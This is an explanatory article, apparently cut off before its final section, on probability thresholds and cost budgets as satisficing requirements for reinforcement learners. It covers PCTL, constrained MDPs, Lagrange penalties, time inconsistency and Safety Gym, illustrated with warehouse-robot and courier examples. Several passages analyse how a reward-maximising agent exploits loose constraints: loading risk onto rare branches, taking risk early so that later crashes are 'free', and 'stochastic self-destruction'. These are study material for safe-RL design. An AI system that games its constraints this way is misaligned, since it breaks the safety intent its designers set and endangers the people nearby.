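# Probability thresholds and cost budgets as good-enough requirements for reinforcement learners

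## What it means to require good enough of a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each step. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers use the method for robots, game-playing programs and language models, and the reward usually represents the task, such as reaching a destination, winning or pleasing a user. Designers often have a further requirement that they don't want the agent to trade away for reward, and they can express it as a numerical limit. For example, a robot must arrive with probability at least 0.9, or its expected energy use must stay below a set amount. As far as this requirement goes, all behaviours that meet it are equally acceptable.

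### States, actions and policies

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

For example, a robot might have to cross a warehouse with a wet floor in two stretches, picking a speed before each one. It has a 1% chance of skidding into a shelf on a slow stretch and a 4% chance on a fast one. The run ends when the robot crashes or arrives. The robot receives a reward of 2 points each time it sets out fast and 1 point each time it sets out slowly. This MDP has four states (start, halfway, goal, crash) and two actions.

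A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each situation. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) distinguishes two ways a policy can involve chance. The agent can draw a whole deterministic policy at the start of a run and keep to it, or it can draw a new action at every state. The robot has four deterministic policies.

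| First stretch, second stretch | Probability of arriving | Probability of crashing | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| slow, slow | 0.9801 | 0.0199 | 1.99 |
| slow, fast | 0.9504 | 0.0496 | 2.98 |
| fast, slow | 0.9504 | 0.0496 | 2.96 |
| fast, fast | 0.9216 | 0.0784 | 3.92 |

The expected reward of "slow, fast" is 1 + 0.99 × 2, because the robot has a 99% chance of reaching the second stretch. An agent that only maximises reward drives fast twice. If the designer wants a crash probability of at most 0.05, that policy fails the requirement and the other three meet it.

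### Formulas about a policy and formulas about a run

Computer scientists write such requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). A compact version of its grammar, close to the one in Rickard and colleagues, is

$$\Phi ::= \text{true} \mid a \mid \neg\Phi \mid \Phi\wedge\Phi \mid P_{\sim\lambda}(\psi) \qquad\qquad \psi ::= \Phi\;U\;\Phi$$

Here a is a label on states, such as "goal" or "crash", ~ stands for one of <, ≤, ≥ and >, and λ is a probability threshold between 0 and 1. Φ formulas are true or false at a state, while ψ formulas are true or false of a run, the sequence of states the agent passes through. U means "until", so the right side must hold at some step and the left side must hold at every step before it. "Eventually Φ", written F Φ, is short for "true until Φ".

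P≥0.9(F goal) means "with probability at least 0.9, the agent eventually reaches the goal", and P≤0.05(F crash) means "with probability at most 0.05, the agent eventually crashes". Once a policy is fixed, no choices remain, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves by chance alone. The probability of reaching the goal (or crashing) is then the sum of the probabilities of all the runs that do so, which can be compared with the threshold. All four of the robot's policies meet the 0.9 requirement, and three of them meet the 0.05 one.

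The grammar also allows nested formulas. For example, P≥0.9(F P≤0.01(F crash)) means that, with probability at least 0.9, the agent reaches a state from which a crash is at most 1% likely.

The sum covers all the policy's runs, so no single run can show that the policy met the threshold, and watching a few more doesn't help much. The "fast, fast" policy breaks the 0.05 limit but has about a 44% chance of completing ten crossings without a crash. The "slow, fast" policy keeps to the limit but has about a 64% chance of crashing at least once in twenty crossings.

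A designer who knows the transition probabilities can compute the sum directly, but otherwise has to estimate it from many runs. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and they test their method on a humanoid robot and a small drone. In their theory, each policy update uses a batch of independent runs. The batch size that guarantees a given accuracy grows with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. For an error of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure per update, the part of their bound that concerns the constraint's value comes to about 88,000 runs, though fewer may be enough.

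Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs, has the same "eventually" and "until" operators as PCTL but no probabilities. An LTL formula is true or false of a single run. F goal is true of a run in which the robot arrives, and G ¬crash, where G means "always", is true of a run without a crash. LTL operators can be stacked directly. For example, G F charged is true of an endless run in which the robot has a full battery again and again, whereas PCTL needs a probability operator between the G and the F. After one crash, we know that the run has violated G ¬crash, but not whether the policy meets P≤0.05(F crash).

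LTL can still be used to assess a policy once we define the policy's value for a specification. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) defines this value as the probability that the policy produces a run satisfying the specification. A designer can then either set a threshold for that probability or try to maximize it.

### Turning a probability threshold into a cost budget

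Reinforcement learning researchers more often write requirements as budgets. A constrained MDP (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more costs besides the reward, each with a limit on its expected total. With one cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; E_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad E_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d$$

where r is the reward at step t, c the cost, π the policy and d the cost budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular ways of stating a safety requirement. They put its popularity down to the likeness between cost and reward: both are expected sums, so much of the theory and many of the algorithms carry over.

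A budget can limit fuel or money, which a probability threshold alone can't do. It can also express a probability threshold exactly, as Geibel and Wysotzki prove in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011). In their construction, entering a bad state ends the run and adds a cost of 1, and nothing else has a cost. The total cost of a run is then 1 if it enters a bad state and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected total cost equals the probability of entering a bad state. For the robot, P≤0.05(F crash) becomes a budget of d = 0.05. The "slow, fast" policy has an expected cost of 0.01 on the first stretch and 0.99 × 0.04 = 0.0396 on the second, which gives the 0.0496 in the table.

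A lower threshold works the same way with the inequality reversed. The agent receives a credit of 1 the first time it reaches the goal, and its expected credit must be at least 0.9.

The proof depends on counting at most one violation per run. Suppose instead that a robot can enter a forbidden zone, stay there for five steps and leave, and that the designer assigns a cost of 1 to every step inside. A policy that does this on 4% of its runs has an expected cost of 0.2, so it meets a 0.05 threshold on the probability but exceeds a 0.05 budget on the cost. Wachi and colleagues give the general inequality that the probability of ever visiting an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits. Counting every visit is therefore conservative, since it rejects some acceptable policies but accepts no unacceptable ones. Repeated visits also explain why Mestres and colleagues can write that cumulative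 costs and probability constraints are not equivalent, although Geibel and Wysotzki prove an equality. The equality requires runs that stop at the first violation, or a state that records whether one has happened.

Discounting is a more serious problem. Most reinforcement learning algorithms multiply the reward or cost at step t by γ^t, with γ a little under 1, so that later events weigh less. Geibel and Wysotzki's proof uses γ = 1 for the cost. With γ = 0.95, a crash at step 60 counts as only 0.046, so a policy that is certain to crash at that step stays within a budget of 0.05. A short proof in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) shows that a discounted budget limits an average of the crash probabilities over all horizons, with nearer horizons weighing more. A designer may want that, but it is a different requirement from P≤0.05(F crash).

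### Simon's satisficing

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that people facing hard decisions lack the information and computing power to find the best option, and he described simpler procedures that they could carry out. In the simplest, the pay-off of an outcome is either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards 15,000 dollars as an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. He might prefer 25,000 dollars to 16,000, but he can't compare the two offers because they come one at a time.

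The word "satisficing" came a year later, in a follow-up paper. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), gives the definition that fits best here. The decision maker has an aspiration about how good an option to find, and on finding one that meets it will "terminate the search and choose that alternative". Satisficing thus requires a level that separates good enough from not good enough, and a search that stops once an option reaches that level.

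Simon had already used linear programming, which optimises under linear constraints, to draw the distinction between feasible and optimal plans that matters for constrained MDPs. Testing whether a plan is feasible means checking that it satisfies a list of inequalities, while finding the optimal plan also requires picking the feasible plan with the highest pay-off. If the planner only wants the pay-off to exceed some amount, that requirement becomes one more inequality on the list, and there is no need to search for the optimal plan.

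Simon's rule for choice under uncertainty was stricter than the probability thresholds set for learning agents. It called for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. None of the robot's policies would pass, because each can end in a crash. A probability threshold applies to the policy as a whole, so a policy can be satisfactory even if a few of its runs are not. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, make a similar distinction for an agent that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown pay-offs. A threshold on an option's mean reward does not account for how widely the rewards vary, so they define separate objectives with a threshold on each individual reward.

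The other difference is who sets the level. In Simon's account, the person choosing sets it, and raises it when good options are plentiful and lowers it when they are scarce. For a learning agent, the designer sets the threshold, and it stays fixed. The 0.05 limit would hardly be a safety requirement if it rose whenever the floor got wetter.

### Two readings of "ought"

A requirement imposed from outside looks much like an obligation. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has more than one account of obligation, and the choice among them matters for thresholds.

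On one reading, something is obligatory if it holds in all the best outcomes. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses a logic of this type, Expected Act Utilitarianism, in which an agent ought to bring about whatever holds when it maximizes expected value. What the agent ought to do therefore depends on how value is measured. The robot ought to drive fast twice if value is its reward, but slowly twice if value is its probability of arriving.

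On the threshold reading, something is obligatory if every acceptable option ensures it. With a crash limit of 0.05, the robot's acceptable deterministic policies are "slow, slow", "slow, fast" and "fast, slow". All three include a slow stretch, so the robot ought to drive slowly at least once, but it has no duty to do so on either stretch in particular. Driving slowly on both is permissible and safer than duty requires. On the best-outcome reading, if safety is the measure of value, the robot can't be safer than duty requires, because the safest policy is its duty.

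If every best option is also acceptable, the threshold reading is never stricter than the best-outcome reading, and it is usually less strict. The two readings can contradict each other when the best options by some measure are unacceptable. For example, "fast, fast" is the best option by reward, but it is unacceptable.

The threshold reading also has problems, the most obvious being that the number looks arbitrary. Makarova and Abbas raise this objection (why not 0.51, or 0.99?) and answer that in engineering the figure often comes from a study of how often components fail and from a wider case about what risk is acceptable in that use. That seems a fair answer for aircraft parts but a weaker one where no such study exists. Another problem is that the acceptable set may be empty. If the designer lowers the crash limit to 0.01, even "slow, slow" fails. With no acceptable options, it is trivially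 true that every acceptable option secures any given result, so the robot would have a duty to do everything, including contradictory things. The best-outcome reading avoids this because a finite list of policies always has a best member.

A number in the formula doesn't settle whether "ought" requires the best outcome or a good-enough one. In the logic of Makarova and Abbas, one can write that a robot ought to secure at least a 50% chance of reaching the goal without falling into a pit. The threshold is part of what the robot ought to bring about, but "ought" still refers to the best outcome, so the sentence is true if the optimal policy happens to meet the threshold.

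### Three problems that look alike

"Train the agent to meet P≥0.9(F goal)" can mean three different problems, and papers on all three use much the same vocabulary.

**Finding any acceptable policy** is the synthesis problem in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025), where the task is to produce some policy that satisfies a given formula in a given MDP. For the robot under the 0.05 crash limit, any of the three acceptable policies is a full answer. In *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games*, Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi (2021) pose the same kind of problem for games between a system and its environment. They call it the "satisficing problem" and recommend it over optimisation in many cases. *Synthesis from Satisficing and Temporal Goals* (2022) combines it with LTL, so the strategy has to satisfy a formula and keep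 the pay-off of every resulting play at or above a set value. The acceptable answers are not ranked in any of these problems. Finding any acceptable policy is the only one of the three kinds of requirement that is satisficing throughout.

Asking for a good-enough result instead of the best one sometimes makes a problem easier to solve, as it did for Simon's house seller. Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary numerical methods gain little from it, but that when the discount factor in their games is a whole number, a method based on automata beats optimisation in theory and in experiments. For MDPs, the difficulty depends on the formula. Ohlmann and colleagues report that linear programming can handle a list of thresholds on reaching states, or a list on avoiding them, in polynomial time. Full PCTL can require policies with memory and randomness. For such policies, they list the difficulty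 of the general problem as unknown, and for some slightly richer logics no algorithm can exist. If the agent sees only part of the state, *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) notes that it is undecidable in general whether any policy meets even a single safety threshold.

**Maximise the probability of meeting the formula.** Palasamudram and colleagues study this problem for reaching a target state, and problems with LTL formulas reduce to that case. Rickard and colleagues treat λ as the quantity to maximise. The robot's best policy is "slow, slow", with a 0.9801 chance of arriving. Because there is no longer a threshold, a policy at 0.95 counts as a failure however low the designer's standard was. A designer who does have a threshold, such as 0.9, can still use the highest achievable probability to check whether any policy reaches it.

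Discounting can also make an agent prefer a less reliable route. The natural reward is 1 for a run that reaches the target and 0 otherwise, but a discounting agent values an arrival at step k at γ^k and so favours speed. With γ = 0.95, a route that succeeds 90% of the time in 2 steps scores 0.81, while one that succeeds 99% of the time in 20 steps scores 0.35. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a proof that no translation into discounted rewards avoids this problem in general.

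**Maximising reward among the acceptable policies** is the constrained MDP problem, and most of the research on safe reinforcement learning under constraints takes this form. Geibel and Wysotzki say explicitly that they want the highest-value policy that keeps the risk under the threshold, rather than the least risky policy. The requirement is satisficing because it only separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. The agent still maximises, so it can use whatever risk the requirement permits to gain more reward. Of the warehouse robot's deterministic policies, it picks "slow, fast", which crashes with probability 0.0496 when the limit is 0.05.

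## A courier allowed to crash one time in twenty

This invented example is small enough to solve by hand and shows how an optimiser uses an allowance for risk. A delivery robot, the courier, leaves its depot and comes to a fork. The main road earns it 4 points and never leads to a crash. The shortcut earns it 10 points on average, including the runs that crash, and leads to a crash with probability 0.2. The designer requires P≤0.05(F crash), which means the courier may crash on at most one run in twenty on average, and wants it to earn as many points as it can within that limit.

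If the courier must take the same route on every run, it has to keep to the main road, because the shortcut has four times the permitted crash probability. It can do better by choosing at random, taking the shortcut with probability q. Its expected reward is then 4(1 − q) + 10q = 4 + 6q, and its crash probability is 0.2q, which is within the limit if q is at most 0.25. The reward rises with q, so the best policy takes the shortcut a quarter of the time. This gives an expected reward of 5.5 points and a crash probability of 0.05, which is exactly the limit, so the constraint is binding.

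This happens whenever taking more risk brings more reward and the agent can randomise. The warehouse robot could choose only deterministic policies, so it stopped at a crash probability of 0.0496. If it could randomise, it would reach the limit of 0.05 by driving fast on both stretches in about 1.4% of its runs. A constraint doesn't bind if the policy with the highest reward stays below the limit. With a limit of 0.25, the courier would take the shortcut every time and crash with probability 0.20.

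### Linear programming over visit frequencies

Larger MDPs need a general method, and the usual one is linear programming. The expected reward isn't linear in the policy, because the chance of reaching a later state is a product of earlier choices. It is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. Let x(s,a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s during a run. If every run ends, the constrained problem becomes

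$$\max_{x\ge 0}\;\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d$$

$$\text{and, for every state } s,\quad \sum_a x(s,a)=\mu(s)+\sum_{s',a'}x(s',a')\,P(s\mid s',a')$$

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′,a′) is the probability that action a′ leads from s′ to s. The last equation makes the agent leave each state as often as it starts or arrives there. To read off the policy, divide x(s,a) by the total for state s, which gives the probability of taking action a there.

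The courier's program has two variables, the frequencies x(main) and x(shortcut). It maximises 4x(main) + 10x(shortcut), where the frequencies add up to 1 and 0.2x(shortcut) is at most 0.05. The solution is x(main) = 0.75 and x(shortcut) = 0.25, as before.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) sets out the discounted version and proves that an agent gains nothing from memory. For any policy with memory, some policy that looks only at the present state has the same visit frequencies, and so the same reward and costs. The linear program also limits how much randomness the agent needs. If it has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner, where the number of positive variables is at most the number of constraints (leaving aside x ≥ 0). Every state the agent visits needs one positive variable, and a single cost limit allows one more. So an agent with one limit has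 to choose randomly between actions in at most one state.

*Path-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) uses such programs to maximise reward under several PCTL thresholds at once. The reward is discounted but the probabilities are not, so the algorithm solves a series of programs with the discount factor rising towards 1 (0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on). After each one, it computes the exact probabilities and stops once they meet every threshold. In one test, an agent on a grid had to reach the top right corner with probability above 0.8 and could collect a reward in the bottom right corner on the way. With an added limit of 0.3 on the probability of entering a square between the two corners, the agent still collected the reward, but then went back past its starting point and around the other side. A 10-by-10 grid took about four milliseconds to solve, and a 75-by-75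 grid took twelve minutes.

### Why a fixed penalty doesn't work

A designer might hope to drop the constraint and subtract a penalty for each crash instead. The theory of constrained optimisation even supplies a number for it, the multiplier. To find it, charge the courier λ points per unit of crash probability above 0.05, and refund it at the same rate below:

$$L(q,\lambda)=4+6q-\lambda(0.2q-0.05)=4+0.05\lambda+(6-0.2\lambda)\,q$$

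If λ is below 30, L is greatest at q = 1, where it equals 10 − 0.15λ. If λ is above 30, L is greatest at q = 0, where it equals 4 + 0.05λ. For an acceptable policy, L is never less than the reward, so for any λ this maximum is at least as high as the best acceptable reward. The tightest bound is therefore the lowest maximum, which occurs at λ = 30. Both expressions equal 5.5 there, which is also the reward of the best acceptable policy.

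The multiplier is the rate at which the courier's average score rises as the crash limit is relaxed. If the designer raises the limit from 0.05 to 0.06, the courier can take the shortcut 30% of the time and earn 5.8 points on average. That is 0.3 points more for an extra 0.01 of crash probability, so the multiplier is 30 points per unit of probability.

If a penalty of 30 points per crash replaces the limit, the shortcut is worth 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4 points, the same as the main road, so the courier is indifferent. Taking the shortcut a quarter of the time, as the designer wanted, is optimal, but so is taking it every time and crashing on one run in five. With a penalty of 29, the shortcut is worth 4.2 points and the courier always takes it. With a penalty of 31, it is worth 3.8 and the courier never does. So no penalty makes the designer's policy the only optimal one.

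Szepesvári uses the general point to challenge the "reward hypothesis", which holds that a single reward can express any goal. An MDP with a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy. If every deterministic policy is worse than the best randomised one, as they are here, then maximising reward minus penalty can return a policy that doesn't solve the constrained problem. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy does equally well against an opponent who picks at random, but the opponent can exploit any strategy other than picking at random. Similarly, the multiplier only works if it can still change when the policy changes, and training methods for robots adjust the two together.

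If a customer asked why a parcel went by the dangerous road, the answer would be that the choice was random. Szepesvári thinks that accountability and explainability will make randomised policies hard to get accepted in many applications, and that controlled pseudorandom numbers only make decisions reproducible. But the courier loses 1.5 points if the policy must be deterministic, and in larger problems it is NP-hard even to check whether an acceptable deterministic policy exists. Szepesvári proves this by encoding the classic hard problem of finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once.

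### Rain on half the days

Suppose it rains on half the days and the courier knows the weather when it reaches the fork. Rain slows traffic on the main road, so the shortcut earns 10 points more than the main road on a rainy day and 6 more on a dry one. The shortcut's crash probability is 0.2 in any weather. The 0.05 limit still applies to the average over all days, so the courier can divide the risk between rainy and dry days in different ways.

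| Chance of taking the shortcut (dry, rain) | Crash probability when dry | Crash probability in rain | Overall crash probability | Average gain over the main road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| 0.25, 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| 0, 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.5 |

The optimiser takes all the risk in the rain, because the shortcut gains 10/0.2 = 50 points per unit of crash probability there and only 30 in dry weather. The multiplier therefore rises to 50, so the shortcut isn't worth taking on a dry day. Because the limit applies only to the average, rarer branches can carry more risk. In a branch that occurs with probability r, the crash probability can reach 0.05/r without breaking the limit, so if r is 0.05, a crash there can be certain.

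This isn't a fault if the designer only cares about the number of crashes per year, because the courier crashes as often as it would with an even split and earns more. But a pedestrian out in the rain might object that the courier's crash probability that day is 0.10, twice the stated limit. Gan and Mandal (2026) make a similar objection in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, arguing that when a robot comes to a narrow passage near people, it should keep the future collision risk acceptable from that point on, however safe the average run is.

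PCTL can express this with a nested formula:

$$P_{\ge 1}\big(G(\text{fork}\rightarrow P_{\le 0.05}(F\,\text{crash}))\big)$$

The requirement is now that, with probability 1, whenever the courier stands at the fork, its probability of crashing from there on is at most 0.05. The courier can therefore take the shortcut at most a quarter of the time in either weather. Limiting the crash risk on rainy days lowers the gain by half a point per run, from 2.5 to 2.0.

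Requirements of this kind are harder to plan for. Gan and Mandal bound the expected discounted cost after every history the policy can produce, with a separate limit for each state. Their smallest example starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to the same third state, where a risky action earns 1 point and has a cost of 1. The limit on expected cost is 0 for one starting state and 1 for the other. A policy that depends only on the current state must act the same way wherever the run started, so it can never take the risky action and earns nothing. A policy that also depends on the starting state can take the action in the half of runs that start with a limit of 1.

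Gan and Mandal also prove that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, even approximately, but policies with memory are easier to find. Their algorithm works out, for each state, which pairs of expected reward and expected cost an acceptable policy can achieve from there. It starts with a box that contains all the achievable pairs and repeatedly removes those that no choice of action and later pairs can produce. The agent only has to remember its current target pair, which it updates after each step. For a fixed discount factor, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds a policy whose reward is within a chosen error of the best and whose costs exceed their limits by at most that error.

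### Plans that the agent would not make again

Before it knows the weather, the courier plans to take the shortcut on half the rainy days and none of the dry ones. If it solves the problem again at the fork, with a limit of 0.05 from there on, it instead chooses to take the shortcut a quarter of the time in either weather. This is time inconsistency, which *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) defines as a policy no longer being preferred when the decision maker reconsiders the same problem at a later time or state. This does not happen in an ordinary MDP, because a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it can reach.

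Moshe Haviv published the best-known counterexample for constrained MDPs in 1996, and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) goes through its numbers. Half the runs enter a region where the agent spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. The other half reach a state with two actions. Action a earns 10 dollars a step, while action b earns 20 dollars a step and leads to bad states 10% of the time. The limit on the expected share of time in bad states is 12.5%. Choosing b would bring the average across all runs to 15%, so the agent has to choose a. But an agent that started at this state would choose b, since 10% is within the limit. The agent has to give up b because of the time other runs spend in a bad region that it can no longer enter.

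Chong and colleagues then reverse the example with a lottery, where the agent has too much freedom in an unlikely branch instead of too little. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives a version in which someone wins with probability 0.1, then either squanders or saves the money, and must keep the probability of bankruptcy no higher than 0.3. After a win, squandering gives 50 units of satisfaction and certain bankruptcy, while saving gives 30 units and a 0.05 probability of bankruptcy. After a loss, squandering gives 20 units and a 0.4 probability of bankruptcy, while saving gives 10 units and a 0.2 probability.

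| After a win | After a loss | Probability of bankruptcy | Expected satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| save | save | 0.185 | 12 |
| squander | save | 0.28 | 14 |
| save | squander | 0.365 | 21 |
| squander | squander | 0.46 | 23 |

Chow and Pavone consider only deterministic policies. The best acceptable one is to squander after a win and save after a loss. Winning is so unlikely that ruin after a win hardly affects the average. A winner who applied the 0.3 limit again from that point would save instead.

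One repair is to carry the unused allowance forward. Chong and colleagues prove, under standard optimality conditions, that the original plan stays optimal at every later state if the limit changes to account for the other branches. In Haviv's example, the limit at the point of choice becomes 5%, because 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%. Chow and Pavone call the updated limit the "risk-to-go". It equals the old limit plus the expected cost from the new state, minus the expected cost from the old state. For the courier, this gives 0.10 in the rain and 0 when it is dry.

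This makes the plan consistent but no safer. Chow and Pavone report that their method leads to saving in both cases, with a satisfaction of 12. By their own numbers, squandering after a win is better, because it gives 14 and stays within the limit. For that policy, the risk-to-go after a win is 0.3 + 1 − 0.28 = 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so this limit rules nothing out, and the winner squanders without violating it.

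Haviv proposed making the limit hold on every run instead of on average. That stops the lottery winner, but in Haviv's example it leaves no acceptable policy, because half the runs exceed 12.5% whatever the agent does. It would also confine the courier to the main road, since a single run either has a crash or doesn't. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what a decision can affect. The limit then applies to the outcomes of a and b but not to the region the agent can't avoid, and the agent may choose b.

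This raises the overall average to 15%, so the designer has replaced the original limit, not enforced it. An example in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) has the same problem. The agent needs an average safety score of at least 1/2, but half its runs score 0 whatever it does, so the other half must score 1. A planner that applies the 1/2 threshold separately at each state accepts a score of 1/2 on those runs to get more reward, which brings the average down to 1/4. Local limits guarantee the overall one only if every branch can meet the threshold on its own.

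The courier knows the weather, but Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, find the same behaviour in agents that have to act on uncertain observations. In their example, a rover chooses between two tunnels in a cave. The more rewarding one has an even chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks has a cost of 10, against a budget of 5. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. If it reports rocks, the expected cost of that tunnel is 8, and otherwise it is 2. The average is 5, which meets the budget, so the optimal plan is to take that tunnel whatever the sensor reports. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

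Their remedy is to require, after every history, that the expected cost so far plus the expected cost to come stays within the budget. In a larger version of the cave, their planner never took the tunnel it had observed to be rocky, whereas a standard planner did so 51% of the time. Their planner's average reward was lower, at 1.03 compared with 1.61. Replanning at each step with the standard planner was not a good substitute. It earned 6.12 on the small example, compared with 10 for the planner of Ho and colleagues, and it still broke the history-based limit on some runs of most of the other problems.

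Ho and colleagues also apply the limit after the agent has picked its action, so randomising has no benefit. They prove that if an acceptable policy exists, some deterministic policy is optimal. Their rule would keep the courier on the main road, because its crash probability after turning into the shortcut is 0.2, above the limit of 0.05. The nested PCTL formula applies at the fork, before the courier randomly picks a road, so it allows the shortcut a quarter of the time.

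### After the first crash

So far a crash has ended the run. Suppose instead that it only dents the courier, which then makes a second delivery over the same roads in dry weather. The formula P≤0.05(F crash) limits only the probability that a run contains at least one crash. After the first crash, further crashes on the same run don't affect whether the courier meets the requirement, so it takes the shortcut from then on.

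The optimiser plans for this from the start. If the courier saves its risk for the second delivery, it takes the shortcut there a quarter of the time and gains 1.5 points on average over the main road. If it takes the risk on the first delivery, it gains the same 1.5 points, plus 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 because it crashes with probability 0.05 and can then use the shortcut freely on the second. The optimiser therefore chooses to take the risk on the first delivery. With ten deliveries, the same plan gains 4.2 points and averages 0.14 crashes per run, while the probability of at least one crash is still 0.05.

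A cost budget that counts every crash closes this gap, because a second crash uses as much of the budget as the first. The nested formula also works, but only if the label "crash" applies just at the moment of impact. Each later fork then has its own limit of 0.05 on the probability of a new crash. If the label stays on for the rest of the run, F crash is already true at the next fork, so any policy that could crash and then reach another fork fails the formula. Neither the budget nor the formula includes a contrary-to-duty obligation, which would specify what the courier ought to do differently because it has crashed.

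### Longer instructions

Requirements often involve more than reaching or avoiding certain states. The LTL formula F(parcel ∧ F customer) requires the courier to pick up a parcel and later reach the customer. Reaching the customer counts as success only if the courier has already collected the parcel, so its location alone isn't enough to judge success. The standard solution translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress by reading the labels along the run. This one has three states: no parcel yet, parcel collected, and delivered. Pairing each location with each automaton state gives a larger MDP, called the product, in which the courier satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches a pair marked "delivered". The probability of satisfying the formula is then the probability of reaching one of these pairs, so the earlier methods apply.

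No finite part of a run can confirm that it satisfies a formula such as G F charged. The automaton for such a formula has accepting states that the run must visit again and again, and the target becomes a part of the product where the agent can keep doing so forever. Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, train an agent this way without knowing the transition probabilities. They build the product during learning and reward the agent for visiting each set of accepting states, but they don't reward it for the same set again until it has visited all the others. The main drawback is the size of the automaton. In earlier work it was doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case, while Hasanbeig and colleagues use a type that is only exponential for a large class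 of formulas.

In *How hard is it to solve constrained sc-LTL planning problems?*, Xuan and Wang put one formula in the objective and another in the constraint. Both must be co-safe, which means a finite part of a run is enough to confirm them. The agent maximises the probability of the first formula while keeping the probability of the second at or above a threshold.

One of their small examples shows why the best policy may need both memory and randomness. The agent's objective is to reach a goal, and its constraint is to reach an inspection with probability at least 0.9. Half the runs start in a place where the agent can either go to the goal and stay there or look for the inspection, which it finds on 10% of attempts and then returns from. From there, the best policy is to keep looking until it has passed the inspection and then go to the goal, so it reaches both with probability 1. The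 other half start in a place where the agent can reach only one of the two. There, the best policy picks the goal with probability 0.2 and the inspection with probability 0.8. Overall, the agent reaches the inspection with probability 0.9, exactly the required minimum, and the goal with probability 0.6.

Without memory, the agent can't wait for the inspection and then change course. If it heads for the goal on only one step in a thousand, it has a 99% chance of passing the inspection first, which comes close to the policy with memory but never quite matches it. Pairing the MDP with an automaton for each formula gives the agent this memory, since the state now records which formulas the run has satisfied. Xuan and Wang prove that the best policy then balances the two aims until it achieves one, and pursues only the other from then on. The crashed courier also switches policies, but after a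 failure. A linear program over visit counts finds the balancing part of the policy, and ordinary methods find the rest.

The experiment used a 4-by-5 grid where the agent had to visit A and then B, while meeting a minimum probability of visiting C. In some cells, the agent could slip into barriers that ended the run. Up to a threshold of about 0.21, the constraint had no effect because the policy that ignored C already met it. Above 0.64, no policy was acceptable. Between these values, the agent randomised its action in a single cell, and raising the threshold changed only the probabilities used there.

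## Robots trained under a cost budget

The courier had only one decision to make, so its problem could be solved with two variables. A robot that reads dozens of sensors and sets its motors at every step has too many states to list, so researchers train a neural network as its policy and estimate reward and cost from trial runs. They can find out how closely the trained policy keeps to its budget only by running experiments.

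Many experiments on robots trained under a cost budget use OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) or one of its successors. Safety Gym has three simulated robots: Point (which turns and drives on a flat surface), Car (which has two driven wheels) and Doggo (which walks on four legs). The robot's task is to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of places, and it earns reward for progress. It should avoid hazards (circles on the floor), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each step has a cost of 1 if the robot makes unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. The layout changes at the start of every run, or episode, so the robot can't memorise a path.

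Ray, Achiam and Amodei built the suite, and their paper *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* used episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost budget of 25. A robot could therefore be in unsafe contact for 2.5% of its steps on average. Designers can set their own limit in the software, but most later work has kept 25.

Their case for a limit is close to satisficing. They argue that a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system usefully safer, and that the threshold marks this point. If two training runs end within the limit and earn the same reward, they still rank the one with the lower cost over the whole of training higher, because they also care about the damage a robot does while it learns.

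### A price that changes during training

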